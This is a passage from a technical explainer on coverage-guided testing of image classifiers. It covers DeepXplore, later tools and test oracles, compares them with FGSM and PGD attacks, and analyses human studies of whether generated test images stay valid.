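7. Run all the networks on the new image. If the chosen network's class differs from the others', save the image and record which neurons it activates. If not, go back to step 3.
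8. Stop if coverage has reached the target. Otherwise move on to the next seed, starting again from the first when the seeds run out.

The disagreement term rewards an image on which the other networks remain confident in *c* while the chosen network, number *j*, loses confidence:

$$\text{obj}_1(x) = \sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*. Suppose three networks classify a photograph of a red car as a car, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the search has picked the third. With λ₁ = 1, the term is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3 a few steps later, the term has risen to 1.35. If cars and faces are the only classes, the third network now classifies the image as a face, and the search has succeeded.

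The coverage term is simply the output of the neuron picked in step 3, written $f_n(x)$. The search maximises the weighted sum of the two:

$$\text{obj}_{\text{joint}}(x) = \sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Both terms are differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of their sum with respect to the input, just as it does for a loss. Pei and colleagues raise one neuron's activation at a time to keep the algorithm simple, but they note that a search could raise several at once.

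Because the algorithm picks a new neuron at every step, one search may target several neurons in turn without activating any of them. The algorithm records coverage only for the images it saves, so it doesn't count neurons that only intermediate images activate. The test in step 7 compares only the networks' current answers. If the other networks switch to "face" while the chosen one still answers "car", the image counts as a success, although the objective was meant to change the chosen network's answer and keep the others at "car".

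The networks also have to differ. If two networks are identical and λ₁ = 1, their probabilities in the disagreement term cancel for every image, so the term's gradient is zero and gives no direction. Pei and colleagues measured how much difference the search needs by pairing LeNet-1, a small MNIST network, with slightly altered copies of itself. They allowed up to 1,000 steps per seed and averaged over 100 seeds. When the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within that limit. It took 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. Changing the architecture had a much larger effect. Adding one filter to each convolutional layer reduced the average to about 70 steps.

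### The four settings

The weight λ₁ sets how much lowering the chosen network's confidence counts relative to keeping the other networks' confidence high. Suppose brightening an image slightly would lower the confidence of two other networks by 0.1 each and that of the chosen network by 0.15. The disagreement term would change by −0.2 + 0.15λ₁. With λ₁ = 1, the change is −0.05, so the search darkens the image instead. With λ₁ = 2, it is +0.1, so the search brightens the image.

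The weight λ₂ balances disagreement against coverage. Suppose brightening the image would lower the chosen network's confidence by 0.2, leave the other networks' confidence unchanged, and lower the target neuron's output by 0.5. With λ₁ = 1, brightening changes the sum by 0.2 − 0.5λ₂. At λ₂ = 0.1 the search brightens the image to get a disagreement, and at λ₂ = 1 it darkens the image to activate the neuron. The balance also shifts during a search, because softmax probabilities barely respond to small changes while a network is almost certain of its answer, as Carlini and Wagner found. A hidden neuron's output does not pass through softmax, so the coverage term may dominate the early steps even when λ₂ is small.

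The step size *s* sets how much the image changes in each iteration. Steps that are too large can make the search oscillate around the best point, and steps that are too small slow it down. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds the threshold *t*, so a higher *t* leaves more neurons still to be activated and makes each one harder to activate.

For the image classifiers, Pei and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, λ₂ to 0.1, the step size *s* to 10 and the activation threshold *t* to 0 unless they stated otherwise. With *t* at 0, a neuron that replaces negative values with zero is active whenever its output is positive. They chose these values by experiment, to find many disagreements and reach high coverage. They also timed how long the search took to find its first disagreement under other settings, and the fastest step size differed between datasets. On ImageNet, the search took 9.3 seconds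 with a step size of 0.01, 1.06 seconds with 10 and 6.66 seconds with 100. On MNIST, the smallest step was the fastest, at 0.19 seconds compared with 0.62 for a step of 10.

DeepXplore also concludes that 0.5 tends to be the best value for λ₂, but the timings are weak support for this. They measure the time to the first disagreement, which favours a search that gives coverage little weight, and 0.5 was the smallest value timed. The main experiments used 0.1, which was not timed.

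### Which changes the search may make

The constraint in step 5 determines what the generated images look like. Without it, the search would add the same kind of fine noise as an adversarial attack. Pei and colleagues considered Lagrange multipliers, the standard way to build constraints into an optimisation problem, but found that most of their constraints did not fit that method. They wrote simple rules for editing the gradient instead. The seed is a valid image and each edited step keeps it valid, so every generated image obeys the rules. All pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and three further rules restrict the changes to ones that imitate things that happen to a camera.

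The lighting rule brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient's mean. For four pixels with derivatives of 0.6, −0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.05, so all four get brighter. FGSM would brighten the first and last and darken the other two. In the paper's example, the change is one step size. At *s* = 10, that is 10 brightness levels out of 255, already more than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 for an entire attack.

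The rectangle rule imitates something blocking part of the lens by applying the gradient only inside one small rectangle, which the search may place anywhere in the image. The third rule imitates dirt. At each step it selects a tiny square patch, and if the mean gradient there is positive, which would brighten the patch, it sets the gradient there to zero. Dark specks therefore build up in several places during the search.

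Pei and colleagues show example images for all three rules, but they used only the lighting rule in every other image experiment. Apart from clipping at black and white, this rule can only make a seed image uniformly lighter or darker. A tester could find the same failures by trying a range of brightness levels, without computing any gradient. The gradient only determines whether the search lightens or darkens the image, which is far less than it contributes to an attack that sets 150,528 pixel values separately.

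None of the three rules limits the total size of the change. DeepXplore does not need the changed image to keep the seed's label, so it can detect a disagreement between the networks however much the image has changed. But such a disagreement may not reliably indicate an error, since brightening can continue until the picture is almost white, unless the networks disagree first and end the search.

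In the 2019 version, Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover only a small part of what happens to real images. The search also needs a gradient, which is hard to compute for effects such as snow and rain. As a possible solution, they suggest generative networks that learn to imitate such effects in a differentiable form. Like a failed gradient attack, a search that finds no disagreement does not prove that none exists.

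### DeepXplore beside FGSM and PGD

| | FGSM | PGD | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it maximises | The loss for the seed's label | The loss for the seed's label | Other networks' confidence in *c*, minus λ₁ times the chosen network's, plus λ₂ times one neuron's output |
| Models needed | One | One | At least two; three per dataset in the experiments |
| Number of steps | One | Fixed in advance | As many as it takes to reach a disagreement |
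| Direction of each pixel's change | Sign of its own derivative | Sign of its own derivative | Depends on the rule; under lighting, the same for all pixels |
| What bounds the change | ε | ε | The kind of change allowed, with no limit on its size |
| What counts as a failure | The prediction differs from the seed's label | The prediction differs from the seed's label | The chosen network's prediction differs from the others' |
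| Label needed | The seed's | The seed's | None to find a disagreement; a vote or a person to decide which network is wrong |

All three methods follow an input gradient, but they differ in the objective, in the limit on the perturbation and in the oracle.

The kinship is closest when DeepXplore's additions are taken away. With only one network and no coverage term, the objective shrinks to $-\lambda_1 F(x)[c]$, and maximising it means lowering the network's confidence in its own answer. The gradient is

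$$-\lambda_1 \nabla_x F(x)[c] = \lambda_1 F(x)[c] \cdot \nabla_x\big(-\log F(x)[c]\big)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class *c*, and it is multiplied by a positive number, so every entry of the product has the same sign as in FGSM. A single signed step of size ε would therefore produce the same image as FGSM with the network's prediction used as the label.

A tester can therefore change one part without changing the others. An attack could use DeepXplore's lighting rule, as long as someone checks the labels. A tester could also add a coverage term to PGD without needing a second network. Most of the tools that followed DeepXplore recombine parts in this way.

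### How later tools changed the parts

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the coverage measure. They objected that one threshold cannot suit every neuron, since some have outputs that are always small and others vary widely, and that scaling each input separately makes the same scaled value mean different things for different images. Their alternative is to run the training images through the network first and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. They then divide that range into *k* equal sections $S^n_1, \dots, S^n_k$ and count how many sections the test inputs reach:

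$$\text{KMNCov}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in T,\ \text{out}(n, x) \in S^n_i\}|}{k \cdot |N|}$$

This is *k*-multisection neuron coverage. For example, if a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and *k* is 5, each section spans 2 units. Four test images that produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 cover 40% of the sections, because the first three outputs fall in two of the five sections and the fourth is outside the range. Plain neuron coverage with a threshold of zero would count this neuron as covered after the first image. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 sections, so a test set must produce many different outputs to score highly.

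The output of 12 lies above the neuron's training range. Each neuron has two regions outside its range, one above and one below. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of these regions that a test set reaches, which is 50% for this neuron. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so it is 100% for this neuron.

These measures still treat each neuron separately. In the clown example, one photograph of a nose and another of a red car would cover both neurons without ever activating them together. Two further measures in DeepGauge apply to whole layers. Top-*k* neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have ever been among the *k* most active in their layer, and top-*k* neuron patterns are the distinct combinations of these neurons across all layers. Patterns can capture a combination such as "red" with "nose", but in a large network almost every image has its own pattern,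 so the measure does little more than count the images. A sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns in both VGG-19 and ResNet50, even with *k* = 1.

DeepTest also uses neuron coverage to guide its search, but unlike DeepXplore, it doesn't use gradients or a second network. Tian and colleagues tested networks that output a steering angle for a car, but their search would work equally well on a classifier. The search applies two randomly chosen transformations to an image, such as rotation, blurring, fog or rain. If coverage rises, it keeps the new image for further changes and tries the same transformations first next time. A steering angle counts as an error if it is too far from the one recorded for the seed image, after allowing for the network's usual inaccuracy.

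For one of the networks, 100 seed images covered 46% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 images, each made with one transformation and without guidance, raised coverage to 75%, while 254 images from the guided search reached 88%. The guided images also combined several transformations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the guidance. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review of this early work, reports the objection that simple fog and rain filters cannot simulate complex weather.

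Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, went back to gradients and came closest to an adversarial attack. Their tool needs only one network and maximises

$$\sum_{i} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i} n_i$$

where *c* is the network's confidence in its original answer, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the leading rival classes, four by default, and the $n_i$ are the outputs of ten selected neurons. The perturbation must stay too small to see, and a failure is any image whose prediction differs from the network's own prediction for the seed. The default setting does not even aim at inactive neurons. It selects those that earlier tests activated often, by analogy with heavily used program code, and the three other selection strategies they tried gave similar coverage.

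On the same six image classifiers, with 20 seeds for each, DLFuzz generated on average 339% more failing images than DeepXplore, with perturbations 90% smaller and slightly higher neuron coverage. The number of failing images is not a fair measure of fault-finding, because DLFuzz can collect many from one seed, while DeepXplore moves on after the first. DLFuzz's perturbations are smaller largely because DeepXplore makes visible changes on purpose. The DLFuzz researchers inspected all 366 images it produced and found none whose true class had changed, which is good evidence that images can inherit their seeds' labels when the perturbation limit is this small.

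Two other tools base their search on fuzzing, a standard way of testing ordinary software. A fuzzer makes random changes to inputs, keeps the altered inputs that reach new code, and changes those again. TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, adds random noise to an image and treats the outputs of a whole layer as a point in space. If that point is more than a set distance from the point for every earlier image, the image counts as new coverage and is kept. With a set distance of 0.5 and one earlier point at (1, 0), an image at (0, 1) counts as new coverage, but an image at (1, 0.1) does not. Odena and Goodfellow designed this measure because they considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy. Unlike neuron coverage, it has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to judge whether a test set is, say, 80% complete.

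The tester also decides what TensorFuzz looks for. In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained an MNIST network with a badly programmed loss, which could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. No image in the dataset triggered the fault, but TensorFuzz soon found images that did. This output is an error for any image, so the test needs no label.

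*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) combined fuzzing with limits meant to preserve the image's class. The tool may move, scale, shear or rotate an image only once, since repeated changes of this kind soon make it meaningless. It may change brightness, contrast, blur and noise several times, as long as either only a small share of the pixels has changed or no pixel has changed by more than a set fraction of the full range. The tool counts a failure when the classifier's prediction for the changed image differs from its prediction for the original.

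DeepHunter can use any of six coverage measures, five from the earlier papers and one new one. Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours with each measure on seven networks. It found 19,500 distinct failing images in total when guided by plain neuron coverage, compared with 34,600 to 54,200 for the other five measures. On ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network, it found none with neuron coverage and more than 6,000 with every other measure. DeepHunter continues only from images that add coverage. After 24 batches, no new image raised neuron coverage, so the search kept making single changes to the same images, and under the strict limits a single change was rarely enough to cause an error.

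### Where the method stands

In a 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing from October 2017, when DeepXplore appeared, to April 2025. Fewer papers were published in 2021, as doubts grew about whether the coverage measures were reliable, but the number rose again from 2022 with new kinds of measure. Among the criteria for ordinary feedforward networks, which include most image classifiers, a third still measure the activity of single neurons, as DeepXplore did, while 35% measure activity across several layers and 27% measure a layer as a whole.

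Many newer measures don't classify neurons as active or inactive. Surprise coverage, from 2019, measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training images, and checks whether a test set contains inputs at every degree of unfamiliarity. NeuraL Coverage, from 2023, measures how much the outputs in a layer vary and how they vary together, without requiring the tester to set a threshold. A measure from 2025 tracks the neurons that matter most to each decision from layer to layer, and compares the transitions in the test data with those in the training data.

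Researchers now also use coverage to choose which images in a large unlabelled collection are worth labelling, and some use the chosen images as seeds for generating more. Guo and colleagues write that the whole approach assumes a link between higher coverage and more errors, and they list the relation between coverage and the goals of testing among the field's open problems.

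## Ways to judge generated images without a person

DeepXplore produces about one failing image per second on a laptop, much faster than anyone can label them. Testers therefore look for a test oracle that works without a person. They can use other networks, rules about how a classifier's answer may change, or programs that compare a generated image with the training data. Each method relies on an assumption instead of human judgment, and researchers have checked some of these assumptions by showing the images to people.

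### Disagreement between networks

Differential testing runs several systems built for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Pei and colleagues borrowed it from software engineering, where testers use it on C compilers, PDF viewers and programs that check website certificates. If a program gives different results when compiled with two different compilers, the tester can conclude that at least one compiler probably has a bug without knowing the right result.

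The same reasoning works for classifiers as long as the image shows exactly one of the task's classes, because two different answers can't both be right. An image that has become almost white has no right answer, so disagreement about it doesn't show that any of the networks is wrong.

Disagreement between systems is most useful when one of them is a trusted reference. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 network on MNIST and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. A tester usually doesn't know in advance which network to trust, as the researchers did here.

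### What a majority vote adds

Pei and colleagues' majority vote, which needs at least three networks, assumes that the majority is more likely to be right.

Suppose three networks each misclassify a share *p* of images, independently of one another, on a task with two classes. At *p* = 10%, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of all images. But the tester uses the vote only on images that split the networks two to one, and for those

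$$P(\text{majority wrong} \mid \text{split}) = \frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

The majority is therefore wrong on 10% of the disputed images, which is the same as a single network's overall error rate. Voting does better only on images where all three networks agree, and differential testing never flags those.

DeepXplore doesn't pick its images at random, so the real rate will differ. Its search is designed to change one network's answer while the others keep theirs. When that succeeds, the majority's answer is the class that all the networks gave the seed image, so the vote labels the new image with the networks' earlier prediction, which no person assigned.

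The search can also end with the wrong networks in the majority. Suppose the seed is a photograph of a cat, which three networks classify correctly. The search darkens it, and people still see a cat, but the networks now give these probabilities:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Dog |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Dog |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Cat |

Differential testing correctly reports a problem, but the majority vote labels the image "dog" and marks network 3 as wrong, although it is the only network that is right. If the tester then retrains network 3 on the image with that label, it learns the other networks' mistake. Averaging the probabilities would give the right answer here because the mean for "cat" is 0.52. If the first two networks had instead given "cat" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35, the mean would be 0.45 and averaging would also give the wrong answer.

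If the darkening also pushes network 3 below 0.5, all three networks misclassify the image as "dog". Because they agree, the test doesn't report an error.

### How often networks share their errors

Pei and colleagues did not think mistakes shared by every network were a significant problem in practice, because developers build and train most networks independently and they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

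Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is evidence against this. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the transfer in 2014 on twelve maxout networks for MNIST that differed only in their random starting points. When they aimed FGSM at one network, the averaged prediction of all twelve was still wrong on 87.9% of the images, only slightly fewer than when they aimed it at all twelve.

They also tested networks of different designs on images that had fooled a maxout network. A softmax classifier gave the same wrong class as the maxout network for 54.6% of these images, and a radial basis function network did so for 16.0%. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. If networks vote on an image's class, matching errors like these can make the majority wrong.

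Later results show that transfer depends on how the networks were trained. Mądry and colleagues (2017) attacked a separately trained copy of their robust CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD and gave the resulting images to the original. The original's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 64.2%. A direct attack lowered it to 50.0%, while images made from an ordinary network lowered it only to 86.0%. Transfer was also common between the copies that Crawford and colleagues trained in 2026, except at very small ε.

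These experiments show that separate training is not enough to make networks' errors independent. They used attack perturbations, so they don't show how often networks share errors when an image gets darker. DeepXplore's networks were not very independent. The three MNIST classifiers all came from the LeNet family and were trained on the same 60,000 digits. Two of the three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, are versions of one design, and together they can outvote ResNet50, the most accurate of the three.

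### Rules about how the answer may change

A tester with only one network can use a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For an image classifier the rule is usually that the answer should stay the same:

$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

Here *T* is a change such as dimming the image, blurring it slightly or rotating it by a few degrees. DeepTest used such relations for steering angles, with some tolerance. Adversarial testing also depends on the relation that no perturbation smaller than ε should change the class.

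If the rule holds for an image and the network's answer changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong. The tester can discover this without a label, but needs one to tell which answer is wrong. If the first answer was wrong and the second is right, the test still counts the change as a failure. The same can happen when an attack uses the network's own prediction in place of a label. The test also misses any mistake that the network makes on both images, so a network that gave the same answer for every image would pass every test of this kind.

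The rule also has to suit the task and the size of the change. Turning a photograph of a pizza upside down doesn't change its class, but the same rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Slight dimming doesn't change the class either, but repeated dimming eventually turns the image black. A person has to decide where the rule stops applying, but then doesn't have to label each image.

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, object instead that brightness, rotation and blur imitate what happens in a camera but don't represent realistic changes in the scene. Their tool makes such changes with generative models. One model describes the photograph in words, and a language model picks out details that can change without affecting the class and rewrites the description. An image generator then draws the new scene using the outlines of the old one, so that a yellow bird on a twig becomes a blue bird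 on a twig. The rule is still that the class stays the same, but it now depends on all three models working correctly.

### Validators that compare an image with the training data

An automated validator tries to reject images that no longer belong to the task at all. The common design uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, each with a mean and a spread, and the decoder redraws the image from a random draw of those numbers. Training minimises

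$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the redrawn image $\hat{x}$ is from the original. The second keeps the compressed numbers *z* close to a standard normal distribution. Because *z* contains only a few numbers, the autoencoder can only learn to redraw the kinds of image it has seen in training. It redraws unfamiliar images badly, and the validator rejects any image whose error is above a threshold.

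Two validators set this threshold differently. Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV) uses the training images and a set of images that clearly don't belong, such as photographs of clothes for a digit classifier, and chooses the threshold that best separates the two sets. SelfOracle uses only the training images. It fits a curve to their reconstruction errors and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary images, say 1%, would have errors above it.

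Both validators treat an image as valid if it resembles the training data, and neither checks whether the seed's label still holds. For example, an autoencoder trained on MNIST learns from digits on a black background. If the search lightens 600 background pixels in an image of a 5 by 0.2 each, the autoencoder will probably redraw them as black, which adds 600 × 0.04 = 24 to the squared error, even though a person can still easily read the digit. If the search instead adds a stroke that turns the 5 into a neat 6, the autoencoder redraws the image well because it was trained on thousands of 6s. The validator may therefore reject the readable 5 and accept the 6, which is still labelled 5.

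### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared both validators with human judgment. They ran five test generators on networks for MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of small colour pictures of house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers of an image-generating model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that define its curves, so it could not handle ImageNet photographs.

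Each tool produced 100 failing images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. All the digits started as a 5 and all the photographs as a pizza. The study recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each image by choosing a class or answering that it showed none. Riccio and Tonella discarded an image if one person found it valid and the other did not. The table gives the share of the remaining images that people judged valid, followed by the share of those valid images that kept their label:

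| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

DeepXplore's invalid images came partly from its lighting rule, which turned some seed images almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella suggest stopping the search once the image is too far from its seed, which would give DeepXplore a distance limit similar to the ε of an adversarial attack.

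The percentages make DeepXplore's results look better than the counts do. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 68 of its 100 SVHN images. They judged 52 of those 68 valid, and about 41 of the 52 still showed a 5. So people confirmed fewer than half of the reported failures as real misclassifications. On MNIST, they confirmed about 69 of 100.

The 50% figure for DLFuzz on SVHN is surprising because the tool is meant to add only faint noise. The noise may have built up over many steps, since DLFuzz limits each change but not necessarily the total. The original images may also have been hard to read, as they are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits. Riccio and Tonella give no results for unaltered SVHN images, so we can't separate these two possible causes.

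Sinvad shows why a valid image can still be a bad test. People recognised a house number in 90% of its SVHN images, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The network had often classified the new digit correctly, but the test counted this as a failure.

The study has other limits. One digit and one kind of food can't represent all the classes of three datasets. The ImageNet samples are also very small. DeepXplore's 94% is 17 images out of 18, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to nearly 100%. For ImageNet, people also chose from a short list that included the expected class, which made that class easier to pick.

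Riccio and Tonella also modified DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network. Their results therefore show how often the seed's label is still correct after DeepXplore changes the image, but not how often a vote among several networks would be right.

### How well the validators did

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, averaged over both validators and all three datasets, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time on average (96% on MNIST, 81% on SVHN and 88% on ImageNet).

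On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image. Its photographs are so varied that an autoencoder trained on them learns to reconstruct almost any texture, including those in images that people found meaningless.

Agreement with people was much lower on DeepXplore's MNIST images, at only 11% for DAIV and 16% for SelfOracle. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people judged valid and accepted all 18 that they judged invalid. It probably rejected the valid images because of DeepXplore's grey backgrounds, which never occur in MNIST. Some of the images it accepted may have been almost completely black, which an autoencoder trained on black backgrounds can easily redraw.

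### Newer generators still need human raters

Most recent generators work in a latent space, where each point is a short list of numbers that a generative network turns into an image. A small change to these numbers can alter the shape of an object or the slant of a digit. The resulting images look more natural than images with added pixel noise, but because the pixel changes are not limited, the original label may no longer be correct.

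*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) introduces GIFTbench, a tool that runs the same search with three kinds of image generator, namely a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. A GAN learns to draw images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The search tries to lower the classifier's confidence in the expected class relative to whichever other class it rates most likely. It can do this equally well by fooling the classifier or by producing an image that really belongs to another class.

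In the GIFTbench study, 364 people checked the failing images, with two people per image. These are the counts for the larger of two step sizes:

| Generator | MNIST: failing | Valid | Label kept | SVHN: failing | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 95 | 22 | 4 |

The diffusion model caused a failure from every usable seed, but people confirmed only 12 of 87 failures on MNIST and 4 of 95 on SVHN. Without the human check, it would have looked like the most effective of the three generators. Its validity rates of 40% and 23% are not directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella, because this study keeps images the raters disagreed on in the total.

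Baresi and colleagues obtained much higher rates with their rewritten ImageNet scenes. Five people judged each image, and at least four had to agree. In a random sample of 300 images, 299 (99.7%) kept their label. In a separate sample of 100 images that ResNet18 had misclassified, 82.7% did. The rate should be lower among misclassified images, because an image that has lost its label will usually count as an error.

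The two figures are hard to reconcile, however. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of the generated images, so a random sample of 300 should contain about 160 failures. If 17.3% of those no longer matched their label, people should have found about 28 such images instead of one. The two surveys used different kinds of question, which may explain part of the gap. Baresi and colleagues use the 17.3% figure to correct their results, which reduces the average error rate of three networks on the generated images from 47.0% to 38.9%.

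*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) returned to using gradients. Its tool, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, with a penalty for moving far from the starting image. The paper compared HyNeA with GIFTbench and with Mimicry, a GAN-based tool from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) that blends the latent values of two classes. Raters judged whether each image still showed its original class. On ImageNet, an average of 78.7% of HyNeA's images were judged to, compared with 46.3% for GIFTbench and 28.7% for Mimicry.

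HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large, but the samples are small. Eleven people judged one batch of images and nine judged another. Together, the batches held 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and only four from GIFTbench. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weissl and colleagues also tested HyNeA on faces and road scenes, but did not ask people whether those images kept their labels.

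A tester can make a latent-space generator more cautious. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did this for Mimicry with truncation, which pulls the latent numbers *w* towards their average $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0.6 every number moves 40% of the way to the average. Lowering ψ makes the images more typical of their class but less varied. Two assessors then judged whether each of 25 failing images per setting was a valid example of its original class. On MNIST, the share judged valid rose from 44% without truncation (ψ = 1) to 80% at ψ = 0.6. Across all settings, it ranged from 88% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and from 52% to 68% on CIFAR-10.

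All of these images had passed an automatic screening, which included a limit on how far they could differ from the starting image. On MNIST, the assessors still rejected 20% to 56% of them, depending on the setting. With 25 images per setting, one image changes the rejection rate by four percentage points, so small differences between settings mean little.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares generators automatically using LPIPS, a score that measures how similar two images are from the internal values they produce in a trained network. LPIPS can show that a generated image is close to its seed, but not that it still shows the same digit, because a single added stroke can change the digit while leaving the two images very similar.

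The latest attempt to replace the human rater uses a model that can read both images and text. *VLTest* (2026) describes a test of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, but its oracle could also suit classifiers. A judge model receives the seed, its known answer and the generated input, and decides whether the answer still holds, has changed or no longer makes sense. It may also abstain. The judge doesn't see the tested model's output, so that output can't influence the verdict. Unlike the autoencoders, this method checks both validity and label preservation. But it assumes that the judge interprets images as a person would. If the judge makes the same mistake as the tested model, the error can go unreported, as it does in a differential test when every network makes the same mistake.

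## How DeepXplore compared itself with adversarial testing

Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore's images with adversarial images in two experiments. One measured how many of a network's neurons each set of images activates, and the other measured how much a network improves after training on each set. Neither experiment compared how many faults the two methods find.

### The coverage comparison

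For each dataset, Pei and colleagues assembled three sets of inputs, each 1% as large as the test set (100 images for MNIST). DeepXplore generated the first set, adversarial testing generated the second, and the third was a random selection of unaltered test inputs. The researchers then measured each set's neuron coverage at activation thresholds from 0 to 0.75. Coverage fell for all three sets as the threshold rose.

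On average, DeepXplore's inputs covered 33.2% more neurons than the adversarial inputs and 34.4% more than the random ones. Only six of the fifteen networks in these averages are image classifiers. Three others steer a car, and six detect malicious PDF files or Android apps. The written results give no separate average for the image classifiers.

The paper also leaves open whether 33.2% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Its introduction puts the coverage of adversarial images at 52.3%. If that figure is the average from the same experiment, the two readings imply roughly the following:

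| Meaning of "33.2% more" | DeepXplore | Adversarial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 69.7% | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Percentage points | 85.5% | 52.3% | 51.1% |

The phrase "more neurons" fits a relative gain better, but researchers often write "%" when they mean percentage points. Depending on the reading, DeepXplore's inputs left about 30% or about 15% of the neurons inactive. Under both readings, the adversarial inputs covered at most about one percentage point more neurons than unaltered ones. Pei and colleagues rely on this similarity when they argue that adversarial images cannot expose different types of error.

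The shorter version that Pei and colleagues published in 2019 repeats all three percentages but leaves out the experiment behind them.

### How much depends on the baseline

For adversarial testing, Pei and colleagues cite the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, so the attack was presumably FGSM. They do not state ε, although it could greatly affect the result. A neuron's output changes continuously with the pixels, so if ε is tiny, nearly every neuron stays on the same side of the threshold, and the attacked images cover almost the same neurons as their seeds.

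A small ε could explain why the adversarial inputs covered hardly more neurons than the random ones, because it limits how much the attack can change a first-layer neuron's weighted sum. Such a neuron might take a 5 × 5 patch of grey pixels as input, with weights that average 0.1 in absolute value. At an ε of 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for their ImageNet photograph, the attack can change the weighted sum by at most 0.007 × 0.1 × 25 = 0.0175. At 0.25, their value for MNIST, the limit is 0.625. Neurons in later layers may change more, because a successful attack has to change the class scores.

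Pei and colleagues could reasonably defend using only small perturbations on photographs, because small changes are part of adversarial testing there. On MNIST, however, adversarial testing usually uses a step of 0.25, which changes the image visibly. Measuring coverage at several values of ε would have shown how much the limit on perturbation size matters.

A stronger attack might not have covered more neurons. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, so its images may be even closer to their seeds than FGSM's are.

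Comparing the methods by neuron coverage also favours DeepXplore, because neuron coverage is one of the two things its search maximises. Comparing how far each method raises the loss within a fixed ε would favour FGSM for the same reason. The experiment does show that adversarial testing, as Pei and colleagues ran it, is a poor way to raise neuron coverage. That is a weakness only if covering more neurons exposes more faults, which later researchers tested.

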